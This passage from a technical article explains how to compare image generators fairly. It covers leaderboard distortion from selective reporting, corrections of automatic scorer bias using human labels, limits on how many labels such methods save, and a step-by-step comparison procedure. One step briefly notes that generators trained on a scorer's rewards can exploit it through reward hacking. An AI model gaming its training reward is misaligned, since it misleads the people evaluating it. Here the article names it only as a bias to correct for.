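Selective reporting can also distort vote leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a language model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest rating by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of direct comparisons instead of 50%. Some of this gain may be real, since the best of ten different versions can be a better model. But when the researchers submitted identical or nearly identical models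 to the real site, extra submissions could still improve a developer's ranking.

According to the same study, closed commercial models appeared in more comparisons than open ones, and the site removed fewer of them. Their developers therefore received more data on voters' preferences, which they could use to adapt later models to the site. These findings concern language models up to early 2025, and image leaderboards may have different rules.

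Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate both benchmark and vote leaderboards.

Even honest votes take time to separate similar generators. A generator that is 20 points ahead wins about 53% of direct comparisons. It takes about 1,100 votes on that pair to shrink the 95% margin of error to 3 percentage points, which is how far 53% is above an even split. An automatic scorer can compare the same two generators on thousands of images in a day, but collecting more scores will not reveal whether the scorer is biased against one of them.

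## Correcting automatic scores with human labels

A few hundred human labels are often enough to estimate a scorer's bias on a generator's images and correct the generator's average score.

### Working back from the pass rate

For a scorer that passes or fails each image, we can reverse the formula for the pass rate, $r = qa + (1-q)b$, to find $q$, the true share of correct images. *Sensitivity* is $a$, the share of correct images that the scorer passes, and *specificity* is $c = 1-b$, the share of incorrect images that it fails. Replacing $b$ with $1-c$ and solving for $q$ gives

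$$q = \frac{r + c - 1}{a + c - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To take an invented example, suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 75.4% of a generator's images. The true share of correct images is then (0.754 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.704 / 0.75, or about 94%. With these error rates, the pass rate underestimates the true share when that share is above 20% and overestimates it when it is lower.

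The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect images equally often. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the other numbers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + \frac{q^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-q)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0}\right],$$

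where $N$ is the number of scored outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled outputs that people judged correct and incorrect.

In the illustration, suppose people label 100 images and find 94 correct. Even with unlimited scored images, the corrected rate has a standard error of 5.2 points. The share that people found correct has a standard error of only 2.4 points, so it would be better to report that share and ignore the scorer.

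Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same human labels alone. If the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the correction is better for true rates between about 17% and 83%. If both are below about 0.85, it is never better. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

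In simulations with 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that about 95% of the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate, as they should. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. On the Chatbot Arena data, however, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to tell similar models apart.

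### Why each generator needs its own labels

Because a scorer's sensitivity can differ between generators, a correction that uses one generator's figure can be wrong for another.

Correcting two generators' scores with the same error rates can't change their order, because the formula subtracts the same number from both pass rates and divides both by the same $J$. For example, GenEval scores Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but human raters ranked Gemini higher. Correcting both scores with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.87 gives Bagel 87.7%, which matches the human result. Gemini gets 83.2%, which is almost 10 points too low, and Bagel's false lead grows to 4.5 points.

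Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened this deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero. But the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, because $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers.

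Checking whether two models have similar values of $J$ is useful, but a shared correction can still give a wrong comparison when the check passes. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Fiedler found no clear difference in $J$. Yet after the shared correction, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 8.9 points lower than the other model's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

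Error rates borrowed from other datasets are a problem for images too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two judges to estimate the rate of label errors in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures. The corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87% when the correction used the judges' error rates on other image sets, and was 48% when it used error rates measured against human labels.

A change to the scorer can also make its measured error rates obsolete. Kamath and colleagues recommend open vision-language models partly because a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

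### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The method also works with continuous scores such as VQAScore. People label a random sample of $n$ outputs, and the scorer rates these and $N$ others. If $f$ is the scorer's number and $y$ is the human label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the estimate is

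$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j).$$

The first term is the scorer's average over the unlabelled outputs, and the second is its average error on the labelled ones. The method makes no assumptions about how the scorer works. The variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(f-y)}{n}.$$

Automatic scores are easy to produce, so $N$ can be large, which makes the first part small. The second part depends on how much the scorer's error varies from one output to the next. A large but constant error would do no harm, because a few human labels would be enough to measure it.

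Suppose a scorer passes 58% of 10,000 images. On 200 other images, it passes 57%, while people judge 59% correct. The scorer underestimates the rate on those 200 images by 2 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 60%. If the scorer passes 90% of correct images and 10% of incorrect ones, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points, and people would have to label about 459 images, or 259 more, to reduce it to 4.5.

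The basic method can also make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the scorer contributes:

$$\hat q_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the average human label, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the scorer's averages on the unlabelled and labelled outputs. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$, it is the basic method. The best value can be estimated from the data. The table shows how many ordinary labels 200 labels are worth with the scorer from the example and 10,000 unlabelled images:

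| Images that are really correct | Basic method | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 459 | 524 |
| 94% | 119 | 278 |

For the stronger generator, the basic method wastes labels, because the scorer's errors vary more than the human labels do. The weighted version still helps, but much less than it does for the weaker generator.

In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below the interval. Even after correction, a judge that poor remains a weak basis for a comparison.

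Prediction-powered inference also needs the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same mixture. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the share of correct outputs differs between the two sets, even when the judge's error rates are the same. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. On a labelled set in which 75% of outputs are correct, its false passes and false failures cancel, so the method estimates a correction of zero. On a new set in which only 50% are correct, the judge passes 60%, and the method reports 60%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would give the correct 50%.

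This objection doesn't apply if the labels are a random sample of the outputs under test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods across a wide range of settings and found that prediction-powered inference had less bias and more efficient intervals than the formula based on sensitivity and specificity, and that a related estimator did better still.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. One version allows the error rates to differ between groups of outputs, which could suit a scorer that is accurate on colours but inaccurate on actions.

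### At most twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels these methods can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a judge's yes/no verdicts and the human labels, $n$ labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary labels, however many unlabelled outputs the judge rates. No other unbiased method that uses the same random samples of verdicts and labels can do better.

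When the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the limit is a factor of two.

For example, suppose a model gets 94 of 100 outputs right, and the judge is also right 94 times. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all six wrong outputs and, by mistake, six correct ones. Only half of its rejections are then justified, and finding that share requires human labels. Combined with this judge, a set of human labels is worth at most 1.88 times as many labels used alone. If the judge's six mistakes are instead accepting the six wrong outputs, it accepts everything and saves no labels.

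A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit on the saving rises to a factor of four. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the potential saving from yes/no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the potential saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

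Dorner and colleagues also calculated that, without further assumptions, a judge's raw verdicts can reliably rank two models that are 2 points apart only if the judge agrees with people more than 99% of the time on each model.

Checking an image may be much easier than generating it, in which case the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. On GenEval 2, the best generator got only 35.8% of its images right, so a good scorer could save more than half the labels. On the original GenEval, however, people judged 93.1% of Gemini's images correct, and the detector must have misjudged at least 17.7% of them. The detector was therefore less accurate than Gemini, so the limit applies. Even with the most favourable pattern of errors, 100 human labels combined with the detector's scores would be only as informative as about 129 labels alone.

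This suggests choosing a scorer by how many labels it saves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) does this when comparing pairs of systems, and tests how wide the intervals are and how often they contain the true difference.

### How good the human labels are

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose two generators both get 80% of images right, but raters reject 2% of A's correct images and 10% of B's because B's images look worse. If they reject all the incorrect images, the human scores are 78.4% and 72%. Each method will reproduce this false gap of 6.4 points, and more labels will only narrow the confidence interval around it.

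Asking raters about alignment and quality separately reduces this problem. Kamath and colleagues also gave raters examples in which the two answers differ. A picture of two dogs, one with two faces, matches the prompt "two dogs" but is of poor quality. They instructed raters to accept a partly hidden object if it was clearly identifiable, and not to mark an image down for showing an unrealistic scene. In unclear cases, such as an apple that could be black or dark purple, raters had to use their judgment.

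*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on one of its image generators, separates five aspects of quality, including overall preference, alignment and visual appeal. For most of these, raters compared two images at a time, but they judged object counts one image at a time because a count has a definite answer. Saxon and colleagues consider general ratings subjective and easily influenced by style, and they counted mistakes instead.

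Using several raters per image reduces labeling errors when the raters' mistakes are independent. If each rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. A true 10-point gap between two generators shrinks to 8 points with one rater per image and to about 9.4 with three. A majority vote doesn't help if an unclear question misleads all three raters in the same way.

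Wiles and colleagues let raters answer "unsure", which they did more often for one of the two prompt sets. These answers can be used to find prompts that need clearer wording. Discarding them after seeing the results is risky, because one generator may produce more borderline images than the other. The study took 2,675 hours for about 108,000 answers, or roughly a minute and a half each. At that rate, three ratings for each of 400 images would take about 30 hours.

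Published studies have often left out details readers need to judge the labels. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers from 2017 to 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation, and only four gave the number of ratings per sample. Many used fewer than 100 images per generator. With 100 labels and a true rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is almost 10 percentage points.

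### A procedure for comparing two generators

The following procedure applies these corrections to the difference between generators A and B.

1. Choose the prompts, the settings and the rating question before looking at any results. If developers picked either generator from several checkpoints, use prompts that played no part in that choice.

2. Generate images with several seeds, such as four per prompt, for both generators. Average the scores for each prompt so that one lucky seed has less influence.

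3. Use a scorer that neither generator was trained on, preferably one built on a different base model from the scorers that were used. Record its exact version. If a developer hasn't disclosed the training rewards, fresh labels still correct the bias from reward hacking, but the interval may be wider.

4. Pick a random sample of the prompts, and for each one collect labels on a randomly chosen image from each generator. Hide the generators' names, mix the order, and ask about alignment and quality separately. Three raters per image are a reasonable choice. Decide on the number of labels in advance, because adding more until a winner appears makes false winners more likely.

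5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each generator. Fiedler recommends reporting these with intervals, along with the difference in $J$. A low $J$ for either generator is a reason to rely mainly on the human labels.

6. Correct the difference between the generators. Let $D$ be the scorer's average for A minus its average for B, and let $H$ be the same difference in the human labels. The corrected lead is
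$$D_{\text{all}} - (D_{\text{labelled}} - H_{\text{labelled}}).$$
Suppose the scorer puts A 3 points behind overall. On the labelled images, it puts A 2 points behind, while people put A 4 points ahead. The corrected lead for A is −3 − (−2 − 4), or 3 points.

7. Calculate a 95% interval by repeatedly drawing prompts at random, with replacement, and recalculating the lead. Keep all the images and labels for a prompt together, because both generators may find the same prompts difficult. With 300 labelled prompts and a scorer that is wrong about 10% of each generator's images, the margin of error is about 5 points if the errors are independent. A's lead of 3 points could then be anything from −2 to 8.

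8. Name a winner only if the interval excludes zero. In this example it doesn't, and reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 840 labelled prompts. If a difference that small wouldn't matter to users, it makes more sense to choose by price or speed.
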